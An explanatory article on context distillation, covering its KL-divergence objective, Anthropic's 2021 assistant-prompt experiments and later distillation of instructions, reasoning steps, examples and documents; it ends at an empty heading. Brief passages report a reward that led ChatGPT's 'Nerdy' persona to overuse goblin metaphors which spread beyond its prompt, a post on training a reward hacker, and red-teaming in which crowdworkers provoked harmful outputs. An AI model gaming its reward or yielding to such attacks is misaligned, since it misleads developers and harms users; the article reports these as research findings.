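# Context distillation: training a language model to behave without a prompt as it does with one

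## What context distillation is and how it differs from training with the prompt in place

Context distillation trains a language model to respond without a prompt as it previously did with one. A prompt, or context, is text placed before the user's input that changes how the model responds. Chatbot developers usually write one, called the system prompt, to set a persona, rules or background knowledge for every conversation. Askell, Bai and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic introduced the method in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) and used it to build a helpful and honest assistant. Researchers have since applied it to system prompts, task instructions, written principles and notes that a model has made on its own past work.

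One reason to train a prompt's effects into a model is that the prompt itself takes up room in the context window, the limited stretch of text a model can process at once, and takes computing power to process. In one experiment in *Learning by Distilling Context*, Snell, Klein and Zhong (2022) trained instructions into a model, which then needed 11.1 times fewer tokens (units of text) per task. *When Context Returns* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that a prompt that stays in use may also expose confidential instructions to users.

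### Probabilities, prompts and weights

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every token that might come next. Anthropic's 2021 models had a vocabulary of 65,536 tokens, so at each position they computed that many probabilities, which added up to 1. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from all the text before it. To produce an answer, software draws one token at random according to the next-token probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

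A language model's weights, the billions of numbers set by training, determine how it turns text into probabilities. A prompt changes those probabilities by adding to the text the model processes, but it doesn't change the weights, so its effect ends when it is removed. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a chosen set of examples, changes the weights themselves in many small steps, and those changes remain whatever text the model processes later. Context distillation uses fine-tuning to make a prompt's effect permanent.

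A cue is any feature of the input, such as a prompt, that is present in training and can be absent later. The same model is called the prompted model when it runs with the prompt and the uncued model when it runs without it. In context distillation, the prompted model is the teacher. It supplies the target for the student, which is the model being trained without the prompt.

### The objective

Askell and colleagues trained the student to minimize this quantity:

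L(θ) = D_KL( p₀(X | C) ‖ p_θ(X) )

C is the prompt, which stays fixed, and X is text from a large corpus. The teacher is the original model with its weights frozen and C placed before the text, and p₀(X | C) is the probability it gives to X. The student has weights θ, which are all that training changes, and p_θ(X) is the probability it gives to the same text with nothing before it. In the simplest case, θ starts out equal to the original weights, so the teacher and student initially differ only because of C.

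D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. For distributions P and Q over the same set of possible answers a, it is

D_KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(a) · ln( P(a) / Q(a) )

with the sum running over all the answers. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms its unit is the nat. The order of P and Q matters, and some later methods reverse it.

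Take a model that can give only two answers to some complaint, a polite one and a rude one. Without a prompt it is polite with probability 0.2. A prompt that calls for courtesy raises this to 0.9. Before any training, the divergence of the uncued model from the prompted one is

0.9 · ln(0.9/0.2) + 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.8) ≈ 1.354 − 0.208 ≈ 1.15 nats.

Training lowers this number by adjusting the scores that the model converts into probabilities. For each answer, the slope of the loss with respect to its score equals the student's probability minus the teacher's. For the polite answer that is 0.2 − 0.9 = −0.7, a strong push upward, and the push weakens as the two probabilities approach each other. Suppose training stops when the uncued model is polite with probability 0.8. The divergence is now

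0.9 · ln(0.9/0.8) + 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.2) ≈ 0.106 − 0.069 ≈ 0.04 nats.

A real answer has many tokens, and the training program computes a divergence like this one at each position, over either the whole vocabulary or only the most probable tokens.

*Learning to Compress Prompts with Gist Tokens* (Mu, Li and Goodman, 2023) writes the loss as the average over user inputs x of D_KL( p(y | t, x) ‖ p_CD(y | x) ), where t is the prompt, y is the answer and p_CD is the distilled model. The average covers only inputs the developer has chosen, so the loss doesn't determine what the distilled model will do on other kinds of input. The target is whatever the prompted model does, including its mistakes, so the developer needs no human-written answers to train on. *Prompt Baking* (2024) describes one way to train the distilled model, which is to sample answers from the prompted model, then minimize the divergence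 on them by training a small set of additional weights while the original ones stay fixed.

### Three neighboring techniques

Context distillation takes its name from ordinary distillation, which trains a student to imitate a different and typically larger model that receives the same input. According to Snell and colleagues, ordinary distillation is driven by a difference in weights between teacher and student, while context distillation is driven by a difference in their inputs. Researchers often combine the two. Anthropic's 2021 team used its largest model, with 52 billion weights, as the prompted teacher for students of every size, so the smaller students learned from both a prompt and a more capable model. *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (Ye, Dong and colleagues, 2026) explicitly allows for either kind of teacher. When the teacher is larger, a gain alone doesn't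 show how much the prompt contributed.

A developer could also fine-tune the model on the text of the prompt, but this has a different effect. Askell and colleagues describe it as shifting the model's overall distribution over text, P(X), toward the text of the prompt, P(C), whereas prompting makes the model continue from that text, P(X | C). Their example is the list of numbers from 1 to 63. A model prompted with the list gives a very high probability to 64 as the next item. Models fine-tuned on the list became very confident at counting once a sequence was under way, but they never learned to give 64 a high probability as the first number. For an assistant prompt made of sample conversations, the analogous failure would be a model that has become more likely to reproduce those conversations but doesn't behave as they illustrate.

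Mu and colleagues took a third approach, compressing the prompt rather than removing it. They added a "gist" token to the vocabulary, inserted it after the prompt during training, and blocked all later tokens from attending to the prompt directly. The model could therefore use the prompt only through the gist token. Once trained, it can compress new prompts up to 26-fold with no further training, while context distillation requires a new training run for each prompt. But the model still needs the gist token in front of the input to follow the prompt's instructions.

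### Prompt removed, kept or swapped

Context distillation is one of several training setups that differ in which prompt, if any, is present at each of two stages. In the first stage, a model generates the training responses or, as a teacher, assigns probabilities to them. In the second, the student trains on those responses. A and B stand for two different prompts.

| Arrangement | Prompt at generation or scoring | Prompt in training | Name |
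|---|---|---|---|
| Removed | A | none | context distillation |
| Kept | A | A | cue-conditioned fine-tuning |
| Swapped | A | B | recontextualization |

Cue-conditioned fine-tuning is training on examples that all include a cue. The definition depends on the prompt used in training, not on how the responses were generated, because researchers also attach prompts to responses that came from elsewhere. In inoculation prompting, for example, the added prompt requests an unwanted trait so that the model shows less of it without that prompt. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (Africa and Holmes, 2026) describes recontextualization as generating answers under prompts that discourage misbehavior and training on them under prompts that permit it. Usage of that term is not settled, and *Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels*, a post on the Alignment Forum, applies "re-contextualization"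 to a form of context distillation, where the prompt is removed for training.

The loss in context distillation contains the student's probabilities without the prompt, p_θ(y | x), whereas the loss in cue-conditioned fine-tuning contains only the probabilities with the prompt, p_θ(y | C, x). The second loss therefore doesn't specify how the model should behave without the prompt. If the polite assistant trains with its courtesy prompt in place, its politeness under the prompt might rise from 0.9 to 0.99, while its politeness without the prompt might stay at 0.2 or rise to 0.6. The loss is the same in both cases. Training with the prompt can still change how the model behaves without it, because the same weights compute both sets of probabilities.

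This carry-over is leakage, in which behavior that a developer trained only with a cue present also appears without it. Africa and Holmes use the word a little differently, for an unwanted trait that shows up in answers within the training domain under any system prompt that does not request it, or under none. Context distillation aims to change how the model behaves without the cue, which leakage does unintentionally. Training with the prompt in place leaves behavior without it unconstrained, whereas Wang and colleagues observe that the distillation loss places no constraint on the student when the prompt is present. A good result without the prompt is therefore no evidence of how the student will behave when the prompt is put back.

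In *P^2O*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared training a model with helpful prompts removed and with them kept in place. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on math problems by reinforcement learning, in which the model makes several attempts at each problem and training favors those that earn a reward, here for a correct final answer. When at most one of six attempts succeeded, a search procedure looked for a prompt that helped. One version of the training used the resulting solutions as answers to the problem alone, while the other kept the prompt in front of the problem. On six math benchmarks without any such prompt, the model trained with the prompts removed averaged 65.2%, and the model trained with them in place averaged 55.6%. The second model also did worse than one trained by reinforcement learning that never used the prompts, which averaged 60.5%. Lu and colleagues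 conclude that the model trained with the prompts in place had come to depend on them.

The comparison covers one model and one training set, and its loss weights each solution by its reward instead of minimizing a KL divergence. It is therefore better evidence about whether to keep the prompts during training than about the exact objective. It also doesn't show how much leakage occurred. The model trained with the prompts still scored 9.7 points above the untrained one, but it had trained on the easier problems without prompts, and that training may account for the gain.

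OpenAI found a case at the other extreme. ChatGPT offered a "Nerdy" personality with its own system prompt, and the reward meant to encourage that personality favored metaphors about goblins and gremlins. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that developers applied the reward only under the Nerdy prompt, yet mentions of these creatures rose by nearly the same proportion in responses without it during training. They were still far more common under the Nerdy personality, which accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses and 66.7% of its goblin mentions, a rate per response about 78 times as high as elsewhere. OpenAI also suspects that some outputs with such mentions went back into later training data. If those examples no longer included the Nerdy prompt, part of the spread was unintended context distillation.

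Training with a prompt in place therefore does not by itself determine how much a behavior spreads to other prompts. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned 120 models, each with one fixed prompt in place. Some habits stayed with their training prompt, while others, such as those learned under "You are a helpful assistant", spread widely. They measure narrowness as the rate of the behavior under the training prompt minus its average rate under other prompts that do not request it. A value near zero means that the behavior is about as common under those other prompts as under the training prompt.

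### The recovered share

To compare deliberate transfers across experiments, it helps to have a single figure for how much of a prompt's effect survives its removal. The recovered share is the uncued model's gain from distillation divided by the gain that the prompt gave the original model:

recovered share = (uncued after − uncued before) / (prompted before − uncued before)

For the polite assistant, this share is (0.8 − 0.2) / (0.9 − 0.2), or 86%. The divergence fell by about 97% over the same training, so the two measures are not interchangeable. In Snell and colleagues' main test of task instructions, the share is 75%. Measured by word overlap with reference answers, their model scored 9.0 without instructions, 43.4 with them, and 34.7 after distillation. Elsewhere they call the numerator, the gain from training, the "distillation margin" and the denominator, the gain from the prompt,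 the "in-context margin". Mu and colleagues similarly place their compressed prompts on a scale from 0, for a model that never sees the task instruction, to 100, for one that sees it in full.

The share of a prompt's gain that distillation recovers is an unstable measure when the prompt improves the score only slightly. In one of Ye and colleagues' experiments, notes from earlier mathematics problems raised a model's accuracy from 75.0% to 77.6%, and standard context distillation raised it to 78.5% without the notes. The share is 135%, but the prompted score is uncertain by 1.1 points either way, so the share could be anywhere from 95% to 233%. A medical system prompt that added 3.8 points yields a share of 179%. In the puzzle game Sokoban, by contrast, notes raised accuracy from 9.4% to 48.4%, and distillation reached 51.6%. That share is 108%, and an error of 1.1 points in the prompted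 score would change it by only about three points. Shares somewhat above 100% can therefore be real, since a student may end up better at the task than its prompted teacher.

The share also depends entirely on the test that produces the three scores. An assistant that recovered 86% of its politeness might have become worse at arithmetic without changing that figure. Ye and colleagues checked for such side effects with a separate test of instruction following. A small model they distilled on notes about Frozen Lake, a game of crossing a grid without falling into holes, recovered about 119% of the notes' benefit in the game. Its accuracy on the instruction-following test fell from 67.3% to 65.1%.

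## Anthropic's 2021 assistant prompt

Context distillation began as a by-product of an attempt to turn plain language models into assistants by the simplest available means. In 2021 Askell and colleagues had seven models with between 13 million and 52 billion weights. The models could continue almost any text but rarely kept to the format of a conversation. The researchers wanted them to be helpful, honest and harmless (HHH), and first tried a prompt as a baseline for more elaborate methods.

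### The prompt

Catherine Olsson and Jared Kaplan, two members of the team, wrote the 4,600-word prompt ad hoc, before anyone had built the tests for it. The full text is on the code-sharing site GitHub, in jareddk's *HHH Prompt used for instilling helpful, honest behavior in language models*. The prompt opens with a short description of an AI that tries to be polite, honest and "humble-but-knowledgeable", and then gives 14 invented conversations between a person and that assistant. Topics include salting the water for spaghetti, flattening a nested Python dictionary and deciding what to do about a tingling hand.

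In several of the conversations, the assistant is honest about the limits of its knowledge. When a user asks about Bangladesh's election of June 1996, the assistant suggests looking it up. The user has no internet access, so the assistant offers what it can remember as a guess and asks the user to double-check it. No user asks for help with anything dangerous, so the prompt has no example of refusing such a request. The assistant comes closest to refusing when a user demands to know whether women should be housewives. It won't give a moral verdict and describes the United Nations' position on women's rights instead.

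The models could process 8,192 tokens at once. The prompt took up roughly four-fifths of this context window, leaving about 1,500 tokens for the conversation.

### Why the team did not fine-tune on the prompt

Fine-tuning the models on the 14 conversations would have freed that space, but a model can memorize such a small training set and lose some of its general abilities. Askell and colleagues also had a more basic objection, which they illustrated with the counting experiment described above. The fine-tuned models never learned to start at 64 because the sequence in their training data always began with 1.

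In a prompt, by contrast, the numbers serve as evidence about what comes next. To gauge how quickly confidence should grow with such evidence, Askell and colleagues used a rule that goes back to the mathematician Laplace: if the sun has risen n times in a row, the chance that it fails to rise tomorrow is about 1/n. After 63 numbers in order, the chance that the next one breaks the pattern would be about 1.6%. The 14 conversations in the assistant prompt serve the same purpose as the numbers, and the developer wants the model to continue the pattern with a fifteenth.

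### The procedure

The team distilled the prompt in four steps:

1. They assembled a body of text, half of it general pretraining data and half from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer websites. They put the label "Assistant" before each Stack Exchange answer to make it look like part of a conversation.
2. They placed the prompt in front of each sample, followed by the label "Human", which signals the start of a new conversation. Each sample filled the space that the prompt left, about 1,500 tokens.
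3. They ran the 52-billion-weight model over the result and stored, for every token of the sample, the 50 highest log-probabilities (the logarithms of the probabilities) and the tokens they belonged to.
4. They trained models of all sizes on the same samples without the prompt, minimizing the KL divergence between the stored probabilities and the student's own.

Storing 50 values per position instead of 65,536 kept the dataset manageable but changed the loss slightly. The training program treated all the other tokens as a single 51st category. If the teacher gives its top 50 tokens a combined probability of 97%, the student can match those 50 probabilities, divide the remaining 3% among the other 65,486 tokens in any way, and still reach a loss of zero. Merging categories can lower a KL divergence but never raise it, so the loss can understate how much the student differs from the teacher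 on unlikely tokens.

The teacher only assigned probabilities to text that people had already written, half of which was not dialogue. The student therefore learned how the prompt shifts predictions about other people's words, and Askell and colleagues relied on this shift carrying over to replies the student wrote itself. They thought the method might eventually handle prompts too long for the context window. They also suggested applying it repeatedly, which they compared to loading the model with a long-term memory.

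### Tests with written questions

The team's main test had about 200 comparisons, around 50 each for helpfulness, honesty, harmlessness and "other". Each comparison had a query with a better and a worse answer, and a model scored when it favored the better one. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) reproduces one in which a user asks how US presidential elections work. In the better answer, the assistant admits that it doesn't know and suggests a web search. In the worse one, it claims to have done the search and gives a fluent explanation with errors.

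Because the two answers often differed greatly in length, Askell and colleagues did not use the typical measure, the average probability per token. They scored an answer a to a query q as

log( P(a | q) / P(a) )

which is large when the query makes that answer much more probable than it would be on its own. By this measure the prompt improved the models' choices, and the improvement grew with model size. The distilled models, run without the prompt, did about as well as the prompted ones.

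A modest loss from distillation could easily go unnoticed in these comparisons. With 50 items in a category, a score of 70% has a standard error of about 6.5 percentage points, and over all 200 items it is still 3.2. Olsson and Kaplan also helped write the comparisons, so the test and the prompt may reflect the same idea of a good answer, even though the prompt came first. Choosing between two finished answers is also easier than producing one. The models scored best on honesty, which Askell and colleagues found a bit ironic because the same models made things up in conversation.

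On the same comparisons, distillation did better than fine-tuning on the text of the prompt, but its advantage became much smaller when two sample conversations preceded each query. This fits the counting experiment, in which the fine-tuned models counted confidently once a sequence was under way. The two conversations likewise place the model in the middle of a series of polite exchanges. Much of distillation's advantage seems to have been that the model behaved like an assistant from the first word, without earlier exchanges to set the pattern.

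TruthfulQA is a set of questions designed so that larger models do worse, for example by repeating common misconceptions. Distillation slightly improved the largest models' scores on its multiple-choice version. (An earlier version of the paper used a non-standard form of the test, which Askell and colleagues corrected after TruthfulQA's creators pointed it out.) The distilled models were compared with plain models, not prompted ones, so the result doesn't measure how much of the prompt's effect survived. Using examples from TruthfulQA itself as the prompt raised scores much more than distillation did.

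### Toxicity and lost ability

To measure toxicity, Askell and colleagues took 1,000 sentence openings from a public dataset, half of them labeled toxic, and had each model write 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens for every opening. An automatic detector scored each continuation between 0 and 1. Average toxicity rose with size among the plain models, and both the prompt and distillation reduced it. There was little difference between the two on non-toxic openings. On toxic openings they performed similarly in the largest models, where the reduction was greatest. Judged by the most toxic of the 25 continuations instead of the average, the small prompted and distilled models were worse than the plain ones on toxic openings, though this measure was noisy.

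Unlike the plain models, the prompted and distilled models also received each opening as a request from a user who wanted to finish the sentence with "something non-toxic", followed by the start of a reply promising a harmless completion. These two kinds of model had the same wording, so the comparison between them is fair. Their lead over the plain models is harder to interpret, because it combines the effect of the HHH prompt with that of an explicit request. The team also had to stop the models from going on to write the user's next message, usually a thank-you, because these cheerful additions lowered the toxicity score by more than the prompt or distillation did.

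Askell and colleagues also looked for an "alignment tax", a loss of ability that comes with better behavior. On Lambada, a test in which a model predicts the last word of a passage, the prompt and distillation each lowered accuracy slightly, with no clear dependence on model size. Changes in punctuation and spacing affected the scores much more than either did. On two tests of Python programming, the prompt made small models worse but improved those with 13 and 52 billion weights. The team did not run the programming tests on distilled models, so the results don't show whether distillation would bring the same benefit.

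### Head-to-head tests with people

Anthropic compared distilled and prompted models most directly by having contractors from Amazon's Mechanical Turk judge their replies. Contractors asked for help with any text-based task and, at each turn, picked the more helpful and honest of two replies from different models. The instructions warned that the AI might fabricate information and asked contractors to check facts if they could. Anthropic randomized the position of the replies and slowed the faster model to match the slower one, so that contractors could not identify a model by its speed.

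The team collected about 6,000 of these choices across 14 pairings of models. The distilled models with 13 billion and 52 billion weights each won 46% of the time against the prompted model of the same size, a deficit of about 28 points on the Elo scale used to rate chess players. If each pairing received an equal share of the choices, it had about 430 and a standard error of 2.4 percentage points, so neither result is conclusive alone, but the two agree. Askell and colleagues describe them as weak evidence that distillation had degraded performance somewhat.

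Models prompted with one sample conversation instead of 14 won 44% of the time against the same models with the full prompt at 13 billion weights, and 47% at 52 billion. The contractors therefore rated models distilled from the full 4,600-word prompt about as highly as models with one conversation in the context window. They may have been poor judges of fine differences, though, since the prompted 13-billion-weight model won 45% of the time against a prompted model four times its size. Askell and colleagues attributed that result to the contractors' brief instructions and their incentive to finish quickly.

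The 46% win rate shows how close the distilled model came to the prompted one, but these win rates can't show what share of the prompt's benefit distillation recovered. Calculating that share would require the score of a model with neither prompt nor distillation. The team left such models out because they would rarely have kept to the dialogue format or stopped at the end of their turn.

### How similar distillation was to prompting

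Askell and colleagues wrote that their method "behaves similarly to prompting". For a chatbot, that is a fair description of most of their results. It is less certain for a model given no cue at all, because the tests of distilled models removed the 4,600-word prompt but kept the "Human" and "Assistant" labels of a conversation. Those labels also mark the turns throughout the prompt, and the team had added the "Assistant" label to the Stack Exchange half of the training text. A distilled model could therefore learn to act as the polite assistant wherever the labels appear and change much less elsewhere. Users of a chatbot would never notice, because chat software inserts the labels into every conversation. The results don't establish how the distilled models would have behaved on text without the labels.

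The smaller models' results also reflect their larger teacher, which was about 4,000 times the size of the smallest student. Only the student with 52 billion weights learned from a prompted copy of itself. When Bai and colleagues later repeated the procedure, this student's loss dropped to very low values because its teacher was the same model with a prompt. Comparing small students with small prompted models can also be misleading, because the prompt tends to confuse small models, which makes them easy to match. The 13-billion-weight student got no visible benefit from its larger teacher in the head-to-head tests, where it fell short by the same margin as the 52-billion-weight student.

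Prompted models also did better on the harmlessness comparisons. Askell and colleagues observed that these models often avoided harmful behavior, although none of the prompt's 14 conversations shows the assistant turning down a dangerous request. They attributed this to the "personality" that the prompt conveyed. Distillation copies such traits, which were desirable in this case, along with the ones the developers wrote down.

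The harmlessness was not robust, however. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) collected 38,961 attempts by 324 crowdworkers to make Anthropic's models say harmful things. By the workers' ratings, models with the 14-conversation prompt were no harder to provoke than the baseline. At 52 billion weights, the baseline was less harmful than the prompted model by an automatic harmlessness score. Ganguli and colleagues call this surprising given the 2021 toxicity results and suggest that fixed sentence openings are less adversarial than a live conversation. The wording of the earlier test may also have contributed to the difference, since it had the user ask for a non-toxic sentence, while the crowdworkers were trying to get harmful ones.

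Their baseline included one sample conversation, which was enough to make a plain model act as a chat partner. In the 2021 head-to-head tests, one conversation had brought the models close to the full prompt. The result therefore shows that the other conversations added no measurable resistance to attack, but not whether the first one did. Either way, attacks that work on a prompted teacher will also work on a student that copies it perfectly.

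### The distilled model as a starting point

Bai and colleagues used the distilled model in training Anthropic's next assistant by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people choose between pairs of responses, a separate preference model learns to predict their choices, and the assistant is trained to write responses that the preference model scores highly. OpenAI's InstructGPT, a similar project from the same period, included supervised training before reinforcement learning. Bai and colleagues had no such stage and did not count context distillation as one, describing it as "much more like simple prompting".

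They kept the 2021 procedure and filled in some of its details. For each Stack Exchange question, they used a top-rated answer as the assistant's turn. They trained on 350 million tokens, less than 0.1% of the 400 billion used in pretraining. They used batches of 32 sequences and a learning rate that started at 5% of the pretraining rate and fell steadily to zero.

At the start of the project, the distilled model with 52 billion weights was the only one crowdworkers could talk to. The first dataset of human choices came from these conversations and contained 44,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 42,000 from workers who tried to draw out harmful responses. For a second dataset, Bai and colleagues had a distilled model write several responses at a time, most often 16, and used a preference model to pick among them. The 14 conversations from 2021 therefore shaped much of the data used to train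 the preference models.

Every assistant that Bai and colleagues trained by reinforcement learning also began with the weights of a distilled model. The total reward was

r_total = r_PM − λ · D_KL( policy ‖ policy₀ )

where r_PM is the preference model's score, "policy" is the assistant in training and policy₀ is the distilled model it started from. The second term penalizes the assistant for moving away from that starting point. It had little force in practice. Bai and colleagues set λ to 0.001, and the divergence usually stayed below 100, so the penalty seldom exceeded 0.1, and they thought it might be unnecessary.

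Crowdworkers clearly preferred the final assistants, trained with reinforcement learning, to the distilled model. The preference model also identified the better answer in 86% of the 2021 HHH comparisons, far more often than any plain, prompted or distilled language model had.

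## Distilling instructions, worked examples, reasoning steps and facts

Anthropic's 2021 procedure distilled one persona prompt. A year later, Snell, Klein and Zhong at the University of California, Berkeley, extended it to any context that improves a model's answers. They distilled task instructions, worked examples and step-by-step reasoning. Later, other researchers distilled whole documents, and Ye and colleagues distilled notes on problems a model had already solved.

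### The parts of the general method

In the general method, the developer supplies four parts:

1. Practice inputs are bare tasks, such as film reviews to classify. A developer can generate them by a rule, take them from a pool of unlabeled text or have a language model write them.
2. A teacher template turns each practice input into the teacher's full prompt, with instructions, explanations or examples.
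3. A student template turns the same input into a shorter prompt, which usually still says in a few words what the task is.
4. An answer extractor keeps the final answer from the teacher's output and discards the rest.

Training then adjusts the student's weights θ to maximize the average of

log P_θ( f(y) | T_S(x) )

where x is a practice input, T_S is the student template, y is what the frozen teacher wrote when given its own template, and f is the extractor. In Anthropic's version, the student template added nothing to the input and the extractor removed nothing. Snell and colleagues found that single sampled answers gave a noisy training signal, so in practice they had the student match the teacher's probabilities, which they estimated by drawing 100 tokens at each position.

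A developer can distill one part of a prompt by leaving the rest in the student's prompt. In one experiment, the student kept the teacher's whole prompt except for explanations of why the sample answers were right or wrong. Across ten tasks, distillation tended to help most where the explanations had helped the teacher most (a correlation of 0.75). On some tasks the explanations didn't help the teacher at all, so there was no improvement to distill.

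### Reasoning steps

Language models of 2022 did much better at arithmetic when they wrote out intermediate steps, called a scratchpad, before answering. Snell and colleagues fine-tuned T5-small on 500 addition problems with the steps written out. This teacher could add numbers of up to eight digits with 93% accuracy when it wrote the steps. Before distillation, the student scored 0% when answering directly.

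To distill the steps, the researchers generated random addition problems and had the teacher solve them. For 57 + 68, the teacher might write that 7 and 8 make 15, carry the 1, add it to 5 and 6 to get 12, and give the answer 125. The extractor keeps only 125, and the student trains on the problem followed by that number. After training, the student answered 94.7% of problems correctly without writing any steps, a recovered share of 102%. The teacher used 8.0 times as many tokens as the student.

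Two other ways of using the 500 worked problems did worse than distillation. A model trained on the steps and then on the bare answers reached 72%, and one trained on both together reached 61%. Distillation also used many new problems that the teacher had solved, so some of its lead may come from the extra training data.

There are about 8 × 10¹⁵ ordered pairs of eight-digit numbers, so the student can't have memorized the answers and must have learned some way of adding. But the loss scored only the final number, so we don't know whether the student carries digits as the teacher did. Because the student omits the steps the teacher writes out, a reader who doubts its answer can't check how it got there.

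*Learning through Internalization* (2026) suggests that the internal method can be quite different from the written steps. In it, small transformers (the type of network behind language models) were trained to track the state of a simple machine over 15 to 25 moves. Training gradually removed the written steps instead of using a separate teacher. Many of the networks, including some with a single layer, became completely accurate on new inputs of the same kind. A one-layer network can't work through the moves in order, one layer per move, so it must reach the answer in another way. *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (2026) gives a mathematical account of a similar training schedule for computing parity, the product of a string of +1s and −1s.

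Snell and colleagues had much less success with a model of 11 billion weights. Its accuracy at direct addition rose only from 1% to 17%, while its teacher scored 97% with written steps, so distillation recovered about 17% of the gap. They don't explain why. The large model practiced on 10,000 addition problems mixed with 65,536 examples of other tasks, which preserved its general ability to follow instructions but may have diluted the arithmetic training. The training also carried over to simple addition word problems, where accuracy rose from 17% to 30%.

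Other researchers later distilled reasoning that takes more computation into direct answers. According to *SkillCore* (2026), this work mostly used separate questions and answers rather than long tasks in which a model uses tools and reacts to the results.

### Worked examples

Snell and colleagues also compared distilling worked examples with ordinary fine-tuning on them. The task was to turn an English question about a database into SQL, the standard language for database queries. The teacher's prompt had a description of the database and four or eight solved questions. The student's prompt had only the description and the new question. The teacher model generated the practice questions.

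| Model | 4 examples | 8 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher, with examples in the prompt | 27.7% | 28.2% |
| Student before distillation | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Student after distillation | 22.1% | 27.9% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on the examples | 13.4% | 18.9% |

The recovered share is 80% with four examples and 99% with eight. Distillation beat fine-tuning by about nine points in both cases, even though the researchers reported fine-tuning's best result over 25 passes through the examples. As with addition, the methods differed in their training data as well as their loss. Fine-tuning used only the four or eight solved questions, while distillation also used new questions with the teacher's answers.

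In *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, Skianis and Likas (2026) found that the advantage nearly disappeared. They gave a model with half a billion weights 16 examples of each of six simple tasks, such as naming a country's capital or doubling a number. With the examples in its prompt, the model averaged 89.3%. Without them, it averaged 88.0% after context distillation and 86.5% after ordinary fine-tuning. LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights, reached 87.9%. Skianis and Likas tuned each method's settings on separate test items, which may have helped fine-tuning compare better than it did in 2022. Their tasks also have much shorter answers than SQL queries, so the two studies don't directly contradict each other.

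Newer methods put the correct answer in the teacher's prompt. Zhu, An and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, trained a student without the answer in its prompt to match the teacher's probabilities at each token of the answer. Ordinary fine-tuning treats one wording as correct, whereas the teacher still gives some probability to other good wordings. Qwen and Llama models trained this way learned new tasks better than with ordinary fine-tuning, and generally lost less of their other abilities. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026) also puts a demonstration in the teacher's prompt but trains the student on responses that the student writes.

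### Several contexts, together or in sequence

Distillation can combine contexts that are too long to fit together in one prompt. Snell and colleagues tested this on four databases whose descriptions were so long that only four of eight worked examples fit in the prompt. The student kept four examples in its prompt, while each teacher prompt contained a random four of the eight. Accuracy rose slightly, from 14.2% (± 0.8) to 16.2% (± 0.6).

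They also tested whether a new context could overwrite an old one. They numbered four classification tasks and trained a student to perform each task given only its number, while the teacher was given the full instructions. Then they shuffled the numbers and distilled again. A student that had properly learned the new assignments should do well with the correct number and badly with a wrong one.

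| Model | Accuracy with correct number | Accuracy with wrong number |
|---|---|---|
| Student before distillation | 49% | 48% |
| Each number practiced on its own task's inputs | 68% | 61% |
| Each number practiced on all four tasks' inputs | 70% | 16% |
| Teacher, with full instructions | 81% | – |

When each number appeared only with its own task's inputs, the student could ignore the number. For example, if every input marked 0 is a film review and the instruction is to judge its sentiment, the student can judge the sentiment of any film review, whatever its number. Mixing the inputs removed this shortcut, because the correct answer for the same review then depended on its number. Even so, on a task about story titles, the student trained on mixed inputs still scored 44% when given the wrong number.

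The two students had learned different rules, but the rules gave different results only on combinations of number and input that were missing from one student's training. A developer who tested only the correct numbers would have seen scores of 68% and 70% and concluded that the choice of training inputs hardly mattered.

Overwriting is useful when the new context should replace the old one, but it is a problem when a developer wants to keep both. *Context Distillation as Latent Memory Management* (2026) warns that distilling contexts one after another can cause severe forgetting of the earlier ones. The paper also shows that, under idealized assumptions, the final model behaves like one with all the contexts in its prompt at once. So even a model that forgot nothing could give worse answers, because irrelevant text in a long prompt can have that effect.

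### Facts from documents

Distilling all of a document is harder than distilling all of an instruction, because a single question usually depends on only a small part of the document. In *Efficient Knowledge Injection in LLMs via Self-Distillation*, Kujanpää, Marttinen and colleagues (2024) distilled collections of about 200 documents each, drawn from Amazon reviews, Wikipedia, the *New York Times* and Reddit. Their main student, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, is an open model with 8 billion weights that also served as the teacher.

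The model first read a document and wrote questions about it, then answered them using settings that made its wording unusually varied. With the document in its prompt, the teacher then computed next-token probabilities at every position in each answer, and the student trained to match them without seeing the document. Errors in some of the generated answers did little harm, because the student learned to match the teacher's probabilities rather than copy the answers themselves. After an error, the teacher's probabilities could still show the student how to recover.

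Each collection had 1,000 test questions, which a different model had reworded to make sense without the document. A language model graded the answers, and the researchers estimated that about 2% of its grades were clearly wrong. They compared distillation with supervised fine-tuning on the same training questions. They also tested retrieval, in which software searches the collection for the seven documents that best match a question and adds them to the prompt.

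| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Amazon | Wikipedia | *New York Times* | Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct document in the prompt | 94.7% | 98.4% | 98.1% | 84.3% |
| Retrieval | 86.3% | 95.6% | 96.3% | 78.6% |
| Distillation, no document | 86.1% | 94.4% | 93.6% | 79.5% |
| Supervised fine-tuning, no document | 75.9% | 89.5% | 87.5% | 69.8% |

Distillation came close to retrieval and slightly beat it on Reddit, where posts resemble one another and the search often picks the wrong ones. Comparing distillation with putting the correct document in the prompt is a better measure of how much of the prompt's effect survived. The original model answered 38.2% of the *New York Times* questions correctly with no document. Measured from that baseline, distillation recovered 92% of the improvement that the correct document gives.

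It isn't settled whether distillation generally beats fine-tuning at this task. *Cartridges* (2025) describes storing documents in a trainable version of the memory a model builds while reading, and reports that the distillation loss added 3.7 points on a test about medical records with the same amount of generated data. But when Cho, Jeon and Choo (2026) distilled scientific papers in *Adaptive-Policy Distillation*, fine-tuning did better than standard distillation on a Llama model and worse on a Qwen model.

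### How much practice a document needs

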